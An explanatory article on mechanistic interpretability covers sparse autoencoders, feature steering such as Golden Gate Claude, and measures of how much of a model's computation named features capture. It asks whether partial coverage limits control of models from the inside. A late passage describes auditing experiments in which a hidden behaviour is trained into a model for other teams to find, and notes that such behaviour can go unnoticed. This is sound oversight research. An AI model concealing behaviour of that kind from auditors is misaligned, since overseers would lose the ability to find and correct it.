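# How far human-readable features cover a model's computation, and whether that limits control from the inside

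## Features, steering and the measures of coverage

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the calculations inside it. In language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, researchers look for features, which are patterns in the internal numbers that represent ideas people recognise, such as a place, a bug in code or a tone of voice. Researchers can measure a feature's strength to see whether the idea is active, and they can change what the model writes by changing that strength. The features found so far account for only part of what a model computes. The size of that part depends on what researchers measure, and so does the answer to whether the rest limits control.

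### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. Most current models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update that list through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

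Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this running list as a residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as a code for the token alone. Each layer takes in a linear transformation of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but this is still few compared with the number of neurons that use it. Every layer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, which typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

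A neuron is one hidden unit in a feed-forward block, and its output is a single number. Neurons were the obvious place to look for human-readable features, because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately and not to other combinations of the same numbers. The residual stream has no such special axes, because rotating it, along with the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But neurons turned out to be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things like these polysemantic.

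A feature can instead be represented as a direction, which assigns a fixed weight to every number in the activation. The feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. The idea was used earlier in word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

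A direction can be a feature without meaning anything to a person. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) decided against defining features as properties humans understand. If AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, discovered an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first, but it would be odd to deny that it was a feature. Their working definition of a feature was a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. For the purposes of control, a feature is legible when a person can describe it in words that predict when it is active and what it does.

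### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks scatter features across neurons because they store more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features can therefore share the space with some interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

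*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h, equal to the first minus the second. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each is independently on 5% of the time, both are on for 0.25% of inputs, and this nonlinear decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder cannot recover more than 50%, however rare the features are.

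Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn arrangements of this kind in training, without being designed to. When the features were dense, a network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

That establishes superposition in toy networks. In real language models it remains a hypothesis, and researchers now dispute whether it explains polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Even when features are at right angles to each other, neurons will look polysemantic if the features are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic.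 They attribute this to the model predicting text better when it represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one cleanly and ignores the others.

### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers should be able to recover the list. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer model with 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model from Anthropic.

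An SAE works in three steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature i in its dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The strengths together form the sparse code, a very long list consisting almost entirely of zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active features, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant b:

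x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes every active feature with a weight set by λ. It includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. Other designs keep the squared error but enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps only the k largest strengths and needs no penalty.

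The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is what the SAE fails to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call this error "dark matter" and study it in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

A made-up case with three dimensions and four features shows where the remainder comes from. The feature directions are A = (0.6, 0.8, 0), B = (0, 0, 1), C = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and D = (−0.6, 0, −0.8), all of length 1. The encoder uses the same numbers as its weights, with offsets of 0 for A and B and −1 for C and D, and the decoder's constant is zero. For the input x = (3.4, 3.7, 2), the encoder computes 5 for A, 2 for B, −0.5 for C and −4.64 for D, and ReLU turns the last two into zeros. The decoder then returns 5A + 2B = (3, 4, 2). The remainder, x minus this output, is (0.4, −0.3, 0), with a squared length of 0.25.

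That remainder is exactly half of C, a feature already in the dictionary. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.25 + 7 = 7.25. Switching C on at 0.5 would make the reconstruction perfect but raise the loss to 7.5, so the SAE leaves C out, even though the pattern is present and the feature has a name. Understating A and B, at 4.5 and 1.5, lowers the loss to 6.75 but makes the reconstruction worse. This bias is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it does significant harm to SAEs trained with this penalty.

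"Scaling Monosemanticity" fitted three dictionaries, of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, to the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and about 65% of those in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The training loss measures neither what a feature means nor how the model later uses the activation. People or other language models label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it fires.

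### How a dial works

A dial is an intervention that sets or shifts one named feature while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues built theirs by splitting each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They clamped one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value c, added the error back unchanged, and let the remaining layers run on the result. They did this at every token. Written out, the whole operation reduces to

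new x = x + (c − fᵢ) · dᵢ

so that clamping amounts to adding the feature's direction, in whatever quantity brings its strength to c. A simpler dial adds the same fixed multiple of a direction to every token, whatever the feature's strength was to begin with. That version does not need an SAE. One can take the average activation on texts that contain an idea, subtract the average on texts that do not, and add the difference.

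In the made-up example, clamping B to 15 turns (3.4, 3.7, 2) into (3.4, 3.7, 15). Clamping C to zero changes nothing, because its strength is already zero and the half unit of C in the activation is in the error, which clamping leaves unchanged. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet reconstructed at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to about a third of it was in the error and likewise unaffected by clamping.

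The best-known feature used for steering responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, it was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE on text alone. When they clamped the feature at ten times the highest strength seen in the training data, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version with the feature turned up online for 24 hours, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes typical replies. If asked how to spend $10, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

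Steering also works on more abstract features. One feature responded to errors in code across several programming languages. Clamping it to three times its maximum activation on a correct program made the model produce an error message, although the program would have run without one. Clamping it to minus five times that maximum on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have had without the bug.

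The settings used to steer features are crude. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond any value it takes naturally, and they suspect this is because related features normally rise together, while steering changes only one. They mostly worked between −10 and 10 times a feature's natural maximum. Near 100 times, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating a single token indefinitely. They also chose which features to demonstrate, and later benchmarks have found that SAE features steer models less well than simpler methods do.

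### Four meanings of coverage

Coverage is the share of a model's computation that human-readable features capture. Researchers can measure it in at least four ways.

The most common figure is the variance rebuilt. It compares the SAE's average squared error with the error one would make by guessing the average activation every time:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

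A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means one no better than the guess. If the activation in the example were typical and the mean were zero, the score would be 1 − 0.25/29.25, or about 0.99.

A stricter test measures how much worse the model predicts text when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the remaining layers. To get a percentage, they compare this increase in prediction loss with the increase from wiping out the activation, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average. The result depends on which they choose. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally and 2.4 with the reconstruction. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 10, the SAE has recovered 95% of the lost performance. If using the average activation raises it only to 4, the same SAE has recovered 80%. Shi and colleagues point out that published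 studies use both baselines, so their percentages are not comparable.

Another measure of coverage is the share of units (features or neurons) whose activity can be predicted from a description in words. Typically one language model writes the description from example texts, and a model then uses it to predict how strongly the unit fires on new text. A description is inaccurate if the unit fires when the described idea is absent or stays silent when it is present. Templeton and colleagues could score the first kind of error but found no rigorous, scalable way to score the second. Even their Golden Gate Bridge feature fits its label only loosely. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the paper, warns that most of the feature's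 activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Counting units also gives a feature that fires very often the same weight as one that rarely fires.

The most direct measure of control is the share of behaviours that steering features can change. To estimate it, a tester could list behaviours, try to change each one using the available features, and count how many change while the model still writes sensibly. The result depends heavily on which behaviours are listed and on how many side effects the tester will accept.

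A good score on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Squared error weights a direction by how much it varies, but behaviour depends on how later layers use it. Suppose a neuron in the next layer of the made-up model responds to direction C. The true activation gives it 0.5 and the reconstruction gives it 0, so anything that depends on that neuron is lost even though the variance score is 99%. If no later layer uses C, the same omission doesn't affect the model's output. Similarly, a feature can match its description accurately even if the model doesn't use it. Steering with a feature can also work well when the reconstruction is poor, because the error is added back in and the model keeps whatever the SAE missed.

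## Why partial coverage might or might not limit control

If people can name only some of a model's features, it seems to follow that they can control only some of what the model does. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can build dials only for features they have found and understood.
2. Some of the model's computation lies outside those features.
3. Some behaviour that matters depends on that computation.
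4. Therefore there is a ceiling on how well people can control the model from the inside.

The argument must also assume that controlling a behaviour requires access to everything the behaviour depends on. Two results from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, appear to support this assumption, but a result from control theory, the mathematics of steering engineered systems, goes against it.

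### How well the premises hold up

Building a dial doesn't always require understanding how the model works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways of matching a network's parts to ideas. In reverse engineering, which is how researchers use SAEs, they break the network into components and then work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with an idea people already have and look for the component that corresponds to it. This second approach requires examples of the idea but no account of how the model computes it. Someone who can sort replies into flattering and frank ones can use them to build a flattery dial without knowing why the model flatters.

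Some methods don't use named features. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes one that calculates a separate push to the activations at every layer to bring a chosen concept into the output, and the pushes can point in any direction. People still need a way to recognise the behaviour they want, so a weaker form of the premise holds. This need matters most where people can't tell whether the behaviour is present.

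The premise that some computation lies outside the named features is much better supported. SAEs fail to reconstruct a measurable part of the activations, and many of their features have no reliable label. Sharkey and colleagues also note that models often solve problems differently from people. A small transformer trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face, learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so features that nobody can name today may still be named later. Some may never be named if models use concepts that people lack.

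Important behaviour may depend on the part of a model's computation that human-readable features don't cover. This has to be tested for each behaviour, because the answer could differ between them. Even where a behaviour does depend on that part, partial coverage limits control only if people need features for that part to control the behaviour.

### Requisite variety

Ashby derived the law of requisite variety from a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A table lists an outcome for every combination of row and column. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, trying to keep the outcome the same every time. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always picks the same column, every change of row changes the outcome.

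Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns. At best, the regulator can get the same outcome in the first three rows by using a new column for each. In the fourth row it has to reuse a column, and that column has already supplied its one copy of the outcome. Each outcome can therefore cover at most three rows, and nine rows produce at least three different outcomes. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the general rule is

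V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator's moves)

For steering, the rows are the situations a model encounters, the columns are the dial settings, and the table is the model. An operator with too few settings could not keep the model's behaviour steady across many situations, and the ceiling argument depends on this kind of limit.

The number of available settings is unlikely to be the problem, though. Twenty dials with ten positions each have 10²⁰ possible settings, so a tiny share of a model's features could supply a lot of variety. But settings count only if the operator can use them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes the variety a system has by design from its effective variety, using the example of a heater powerful enough to warm a room but configured never to run at full power. Similarly, if turning a dial beyond a certain strength ruins the model's writing, the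 dial adds only the settings below that strength.

Ashby also showed that a regulator's capacity can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel, because it has to receive information about a disturbance before it can respond. This constrains operators more tightly than the number of features they can adjust does. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature and left it there, it made the same move for every prompt. Ashby measured variety as the logarithm of the number of different moves, so this regulator had zero variety. Yet the steered model mentioned the bridge in reply to many kinds of questions.

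The law still holds in that case, but Ashby's assumption that outcomes don't repeat within a column fails, because a single setting led to much the same behaviour in many situations. Ashby also covered this case. If each outcome can appear k times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by a further log k. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this reduction buffering. It warns that a popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, omits buffering and is false in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements but still finds food and escapes poisons in a complex environment.

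Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, went further and called the law of requisite variety a limited tautology. He argued that treating it as an empirical truth could lead designers to overlook effective controllers. Ashby himself wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment, since it only describes which tables are possible. For a language model, how much the law limits an operator depends on how much the model's behaviour varies between situations when the operator leaves the controls unchanged, which researchers have to measure.

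### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem much narrower than the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Taken literally, the title seems to support the missing assumption more strongly, because if a good controller has to be a model of what it controls, then people who can't model part of a network can't control it well.

In their setup, a system's state S varies at random, a regulator makes a response R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, was as low as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this makes exactly one response to each state, so R is a function of S.

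To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. Always choosing the response that leads to it would concentrate the outcomes further and lower their entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses that lead to the same outcome. Removing that randomness doesn't change the outcomes, and it leaves one response per state.

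Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this function can be constant. A regulator that makes the same response whatever the system does can satisfy the theorem, but nobody would ordinarily call it a model. Low entropy is also a strange standard for success, because it counts a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F as a good regulator, an example Harwood repeats.

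The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. This is a serious gap for the ceiling argument, which is about what people can't see inside the model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, although they described these as unnecessarily complex.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. The regulator must make optimal decisions, and it must receive some information early and keep it until it acts. There must be a penalty for storing information, so that it keeps no more than it needs. Later information must determine which of many possible tasks it faces, and the tasks must be varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores is equivalent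 to a full set of probabilities for the system's states.

An operator who only wants a model to stop flattering people doesn't meet the last condition. A safety team that has to deal with any fault that might appear comes closer, and has more reason to want a broad understanding of the model. But Wentworth's result applies to optimal control, and a team might manage well enough with less understanding.

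Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator but uses a weaker definition of a model. Whenever a system regulates successfully, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that it updates as information comes in. These beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the system. The theorem doesn't establish how many features an operator needs to understand.

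People often drop these qualifications when they apply the results to AI. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, cites requisite variety as requiring responses to match disturbances, and the good regulator theorem as requiring every good regulator to contain a model.

### Controlling an output without controlling every state

Control theorists distinguish between steering a whole system and steering only the quantities someone cares about. In *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (2024), Montanari, Duan and Motter set out the conditions for the narrower task. In a linear system, the state x changes over time according to

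dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where A describes how the parts of the state affect one another, u is the operator's input, and B describes which parts the input acts on directly. The target is z = Fx, a short list of quantities calculated from the state. The system is output controllable if some input can bring z to any chosen value. Theorists have had a test for this since 1960. If x has n numbers and z has r, the matrix

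[FB, FAB, FA²B, …, FAⁿ⁻¹B]

must have rank r, which means that the input can move the r targets independently. Controlling the whole state is the special case in which F leaves x unchanged, so the matrix needs rank n.

A system with two numbers shows how different the two tasks can be. Suppose the operator can change the first number but can't affect the second, and the target is the sum of the two. The system fails the test for full control but passes the test for control of the target. If the second number is 7 and the operator wants a sum of 10, they set the first to 3. They don't need to know the second number if they can see the sum, because they can adjust the first until the sum is 10.

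The example contradicts the assumption behind the ceiling argument. The operator has complete control over the target even though it depends on a number they can neither see nor change. They do need a way to measure the target. The matching idea in control theory is functional observability, which means you can work out the target from the available measurements without working out the whole state.

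Control may still be limited even when a system is output controllable, which guarantees that the target can reach a value but not how much effort that takes or what else will change. Work on large networks suggests that the effort can be considerable. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) reports that the average energy needed to control a network falls exponentially with the number of inputs and rises exponentially with the number of nodes being controlled. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) found that targeting only some of the nodes can cut the energy substantially, and describes controlling every node as often infeasible and ultimately unnecessary. An operator with few inputs may therefore do well with a few goals but could find that many goals require too much effort.

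Language models aren't linear systems either. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats a model as a system whose hidden states a controller can regulate, but notes that an earlier proof of controllability for language models relied on strong assumptions. The method in "Local Linearity" uses a linear approximation of the computation from layer to layer. Such approximations are most reliable for small changes to the hidden states, and less so for the large changes that steering often needs.

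### A toy model of reach

A made-up linear model helps show how missing features can affect control. Let x be the activation at one layer, and let the score g · x measure a behaviour, such as how flattering a reply is, where g lists the weight of each number in x. Adding a push u to x changes the score by g · u.

The operator has a few named dials, and the pushes they can make with them form a subspace D. With no restriction, the most efficient push points along g. Inside D, the most efficient push points along the projection of g, which is the part of g that lies in D. The ratio between the effects of these two pushes, at equal length, is the reach of the dials:

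reach = (length of g projected onto D) / (length of g)

A reach of 1 means the dials work as well as any push could, and a reach of 0 means they have no effect on the behaviour.

Suppose the activation has two numbers, g is (1, 2), and the only dial changes the first number. The squared length of g is 1 + 4 = 5, and the dial's direction accounts for 1 of that, or 20%. The reach is the square root of 0.2, about 0.45. To raise the score by 5, an operator who could change both numbers would add (1, 2), which has a length of about 2.2. With only the dial, they have to add (5, 0), which has a length of 5, about 2.2 times as long.

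The longer push has larger side effects. If another behaviour depends only on the first number, the unrestricted push shifts it by 1 and the dial shifts it by 5.

In a purely linear model, the operator can still get any score they like by pushing hard enough, as long as the reach is above zero. But real models stop working properly if the push is too strong, so low reach does limit control. With a reach of 0.45, the operator can achieve at most 45% of the change that an unrestricted push would produce at the maximum length the model can tolerate.

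You can't tell how much the dials can control from the share of variance they capture. Suppose that across ordinary text the first number has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently.

| The dial changes | Share of variance in D | Share of g's squared length in D | Reach | Length of push, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first number | 80% | 20% | 0.45 | 2.2 times |
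| The second number | 20% | 80% | 0.89 | 1.1 times |

The dial with most of the variance is much worse than the other. Watching the model's behaviour wouldn't reveal this either, because each number contributes 4 to the variance of the score, so the two would look equally important.

Reach also depends on where the dials point. If they point in random directions, D's average share of g's squared length equals its share of the space's dimensions. Forty random dials in a space of 4,000 dimensions would capture about 1% of the squared length, which gives a reach of about 0.1 and requires a push ten times as long as one along g itself. One dial built from examples of the behaviour could easily do better than all forty. Pursuing several independent goals at once still requires several dials, because k dials can set at most k independent scores, however well they are aimed. This limit is the linear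 counterpart of requisite variety.

Control through an SAE's features is limited by how many of those features people understand, not by reconstruction error in itself. A large dictionary, such as the biggest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, has far more feature directions than the activation has dimensions. These directions usually span the whole space, so some combination of them can reproduce any change to the activation, including one along the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

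Even a small understood share might span the space, since one per cent of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is 340,000 features. But pushing in an unnamed direction could mean turning hundreds of named dials at once and relying on most of their effects to cancel out. The operator could then learn little about the overall result from the names. In practice, D contains only the combinations whose effects the operator can predict. In a real model g also changes from prompt to prompt, so dials with good reach in one conversation may have poor reach in another.

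### Three ceilings and how to test for them

Three problems could limit control. An operator may have no human-readable feature to adjust for a given behaviour. Adjusting a feature may change the behaviour as intended but also have effects the operator didn't foresee. The operator may also have no way to discover that a feature is missing.

In the toy model, having no dial means a reach of zero, or one so low that the necessary push would break the model. To test whether missing dials limit control, researchers could list behaviours in advance and try to change each one both with named dials and with a push optimised for that behaviour without regard to meaning. If missing dials do limit control, the optimised push should change some behaviours that no named dial can change at a tolerable strength, and the number of these behaviours should fall as people name more features. If both methods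 fail on a behaviour, poor coverage is probably not the reason. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, or there may be no simple push that produces the change.

Steering a model along a direction can have unforeseen effects even when it controls the intended behavior very well, because the model may use the same direction for several purposes. Steering can also put the model into unfamiliar states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce. Testing a model with prompts alone would therefore never put it in exactly those states. They might still be very close to ordinary states, and the difference could then be harmless.

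Activation steering can also produce the right answer without putting the model in the state that normally leads to it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets up a test for this with a task whose state has a visible part and a hidden bit that affects what should happen after the next move. Researchers can change only the hidden bit and check whether the model continues correctly from the edited state.

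If unforeseen effects limit control, steering should change the intended behaviour but also shift scores on unrelated tests, and stronger pushes should cause larger shifts. Dials with low reach should shift those scores more than optimised pushes that change the target by the same amount. People should do badly at predicting these shifts from the features' descriptions. Some errors should appear only several steps after the intervention, so tests that stop at the first reply would miss them.

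An operator may also fail to notice that a feature is missing from the set they can adjust, even when the concept is simple. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Fingers are a familiar concept, but someone checking how a model identifies fish would be unlikely to look for them. Operators won't know to correct a behaviour they never see go wrong, however many features they can adjust.

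Ordinary steering tests can't detect this problem because they cover only behaviours that someone has thought to list. Researchers can get around this by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking a separate team to find it. If hidden gaps limit control, teams working from named features should sometimes conclude that such a model has no hidden behaviour, and be as confident as when they are right. Teams with other evidence, such as the training data, should catch some of the behaviours that the feature-based teams miss. These experiments can cover only behaviours that researchers know how to plant, so a high success rate would be weaker evidence that teams can find behaviours a model develops on its own.

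## What is lost when features stand in for a model's activations

Most large-scale measurements of what a dictionary of features leaves out, in variance or prediction loss, date from 2024 and 2025 and used models that companies have since replaced.

### How much of an activation a dictionary rebuilds

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues fitted three feature dictionaries to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, and each explained at least 65% of the variance. But the share of features that never fired rose from about 2% in the 1-million-feature dictionary to 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest but had roughly 12 million working features, only about 11 times as many.

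Those 12 million features didn't cover everything the model could talk about. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recount in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. This suggests that the model has many more features than the dictionary found, although it might also represent some boroughs through combinations of broader features.

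People have a name for every London borough, so an operator could still use examples to build a control for one the dictionary lacks. The gaps are a bigger problem for someone who treats the dictionary as a list of what the model represents, because the list doesn't show what is missing. The gaps also aren't random. Engels and colleagues note that SAEs learn features for things like chemical elements, cities and foods predictably, according to how often each one occurs. A dangerous subject that rarely comes up in the SAE's training text is therefore more likely to be missing than a harmless common one.

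Would a big enough dictionary eventually capture everything? Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the trend in GPT-4, using work that OpenAI first released in 2024. Their largest SAE had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Changes to the training procedure kept the share of dead features down to 7%. They then fitted a curve to the error of SAEs trained with different amounts of compute:

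share of variance not rebuilt = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute spent on training GPT-4. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives an error of about 24%. At the full amount, far beyond anything they tried, it would still give about 15%. Halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes almost 4,000 times as much compute.

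The constant 0.09 is a floor that more compute doesn't lower. Gao and colleagues weren't sure there should be one, but including it made the curve fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, or unstructured noise, which is very hard for a dictionary to model.

The height of the error floor is uncertain. A second fit, to SAEs trained until the error stopped improving, lets the floor depend on how many features can be active at once. This fit puts the floor at about 20% of the variance with 32 active features and 16% with 512, which doesn't match the first fit. Allowing more active features lowers the error but makes each activation harder for a person to read.

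Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a separate entry for each one, but nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features, and that their error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. If that trend has continued, a 16-million-feature dictionary would reconstruct a current frontier model's activations less accurately than it did GPT-4's.

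### What the missing part costs the model

Gao and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations and measured how much worse it predicted text. Their SAE scored 98.2% on the measure usually called loss recovered, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activation to zero. They preferred to estimate how much training compute a model would need to predict text equally well, which was about 10% of what GPT-4 had used. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* likewise compares the result to the performance of a model trained with roughly ten times less compute.

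Both numbers describe the same SAE, but they look very different because a language model's loss falls quickly early in training and then very slowly. A model that has learned only spelling and common phrases already does far better than one with a wiped-out activation, and most of the improvement from a weak model to a strong one lowers the loss only a little further.

Suppose a model's loss is 1.5 + 0.5 × c^(−0.1), where c is the share of the full training compute it has received, and that setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 10.

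| Share of training compute | Loss | "Loss recovered" by an SAE that leaves the model with this loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.13 | 98.4% |
| 1% | 2.29 | 96.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.50 | 93.8% |

An SAE that reduced this model's performance to that of a model trained with 0.1% of the compute would still score almost 94%. The score is misleadingly high because it divides the damage from the SAE by the damage from destroying the activation, which is enormous when the activation contains everything the earlier layers have computed. Effective compute avoids this problem by comparing the damaged model with working models.

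*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, defines its score differently, dividing the increase in loss by the original loss and subtracting the result from 1. In the made-up model, an SAE that raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.13 would get 94% on this score, compared with 98.4% for loss recovered and 10% for effective compute. The log warns against comparing its figures with those from the older score.

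Calculating effective compute requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model in question, which few people outside the company that trained it can produce. We also can't infer from GPT-4's 10% what share of its features the SAE found, because a model with a tenth of the training compute doesn't have a tenth of the concepts.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which subset of a model's computation, for a given subset size, best approximates the model's full output. In various models, a small subset made up mostly of early-layer components could reproduce the head of the output distribution (the most likely next tokens). A set of features could therefore leave out most of a model's computation and still get many of the most likely tokens right, which is another reason a damaged model can seem to work well.

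The 10% figure also includes features that are hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that the GPT-4 dictionary had many of these, and that many features fired with no clear pattern or on text unrelated to their usual concept. If researchers kept only the features with accurate descriptions, the model would presumably lose more. 10% is therefore a generous estimate for anyone trying to explain the model's behaviour entirely through legible features. The figure is much less relevant to steering methods that add the reconstruction error back in.

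### SAE errors compared with random ones

In early 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, compared replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction to moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. At every layer, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions more, by a factor of roughly 2 to 4.5. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose information that is especially important for the model's predictions, and that lowering the reconstruction error might not make an SAE more faithful to the model.

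Much of the gap came from the choice of random direction. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a model is less sensitive to movement in a direction chosen without regard to this. For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, generated pairs of artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the random direction. An earlier baseline, which Heimersheim had helped design, pointed from the current activation towards another one. Moving that way partly cancels the current activation, which alone changes the output a lot, so this baseline overstated the effect of a random direction.

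Lee and Heimersheim ran the new comparison on about two million tokens. At layer 6, halfway through the model, SAE reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as the realistic random shifts did. At other layers the two effects were less similar, and the difference between layers remains unexplained. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect disappears with the better baseline, which is a little stronger than the layer-by-layer results support.

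*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a similar result from moving one activation towards another in small steps and recording the step at which the model's output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE reconstruction of a real activation, and 52.5 when it was a random activation. The model responded to reconstructions almost as it did to real activations, with a small, consistent shift that suggests some loss of information.

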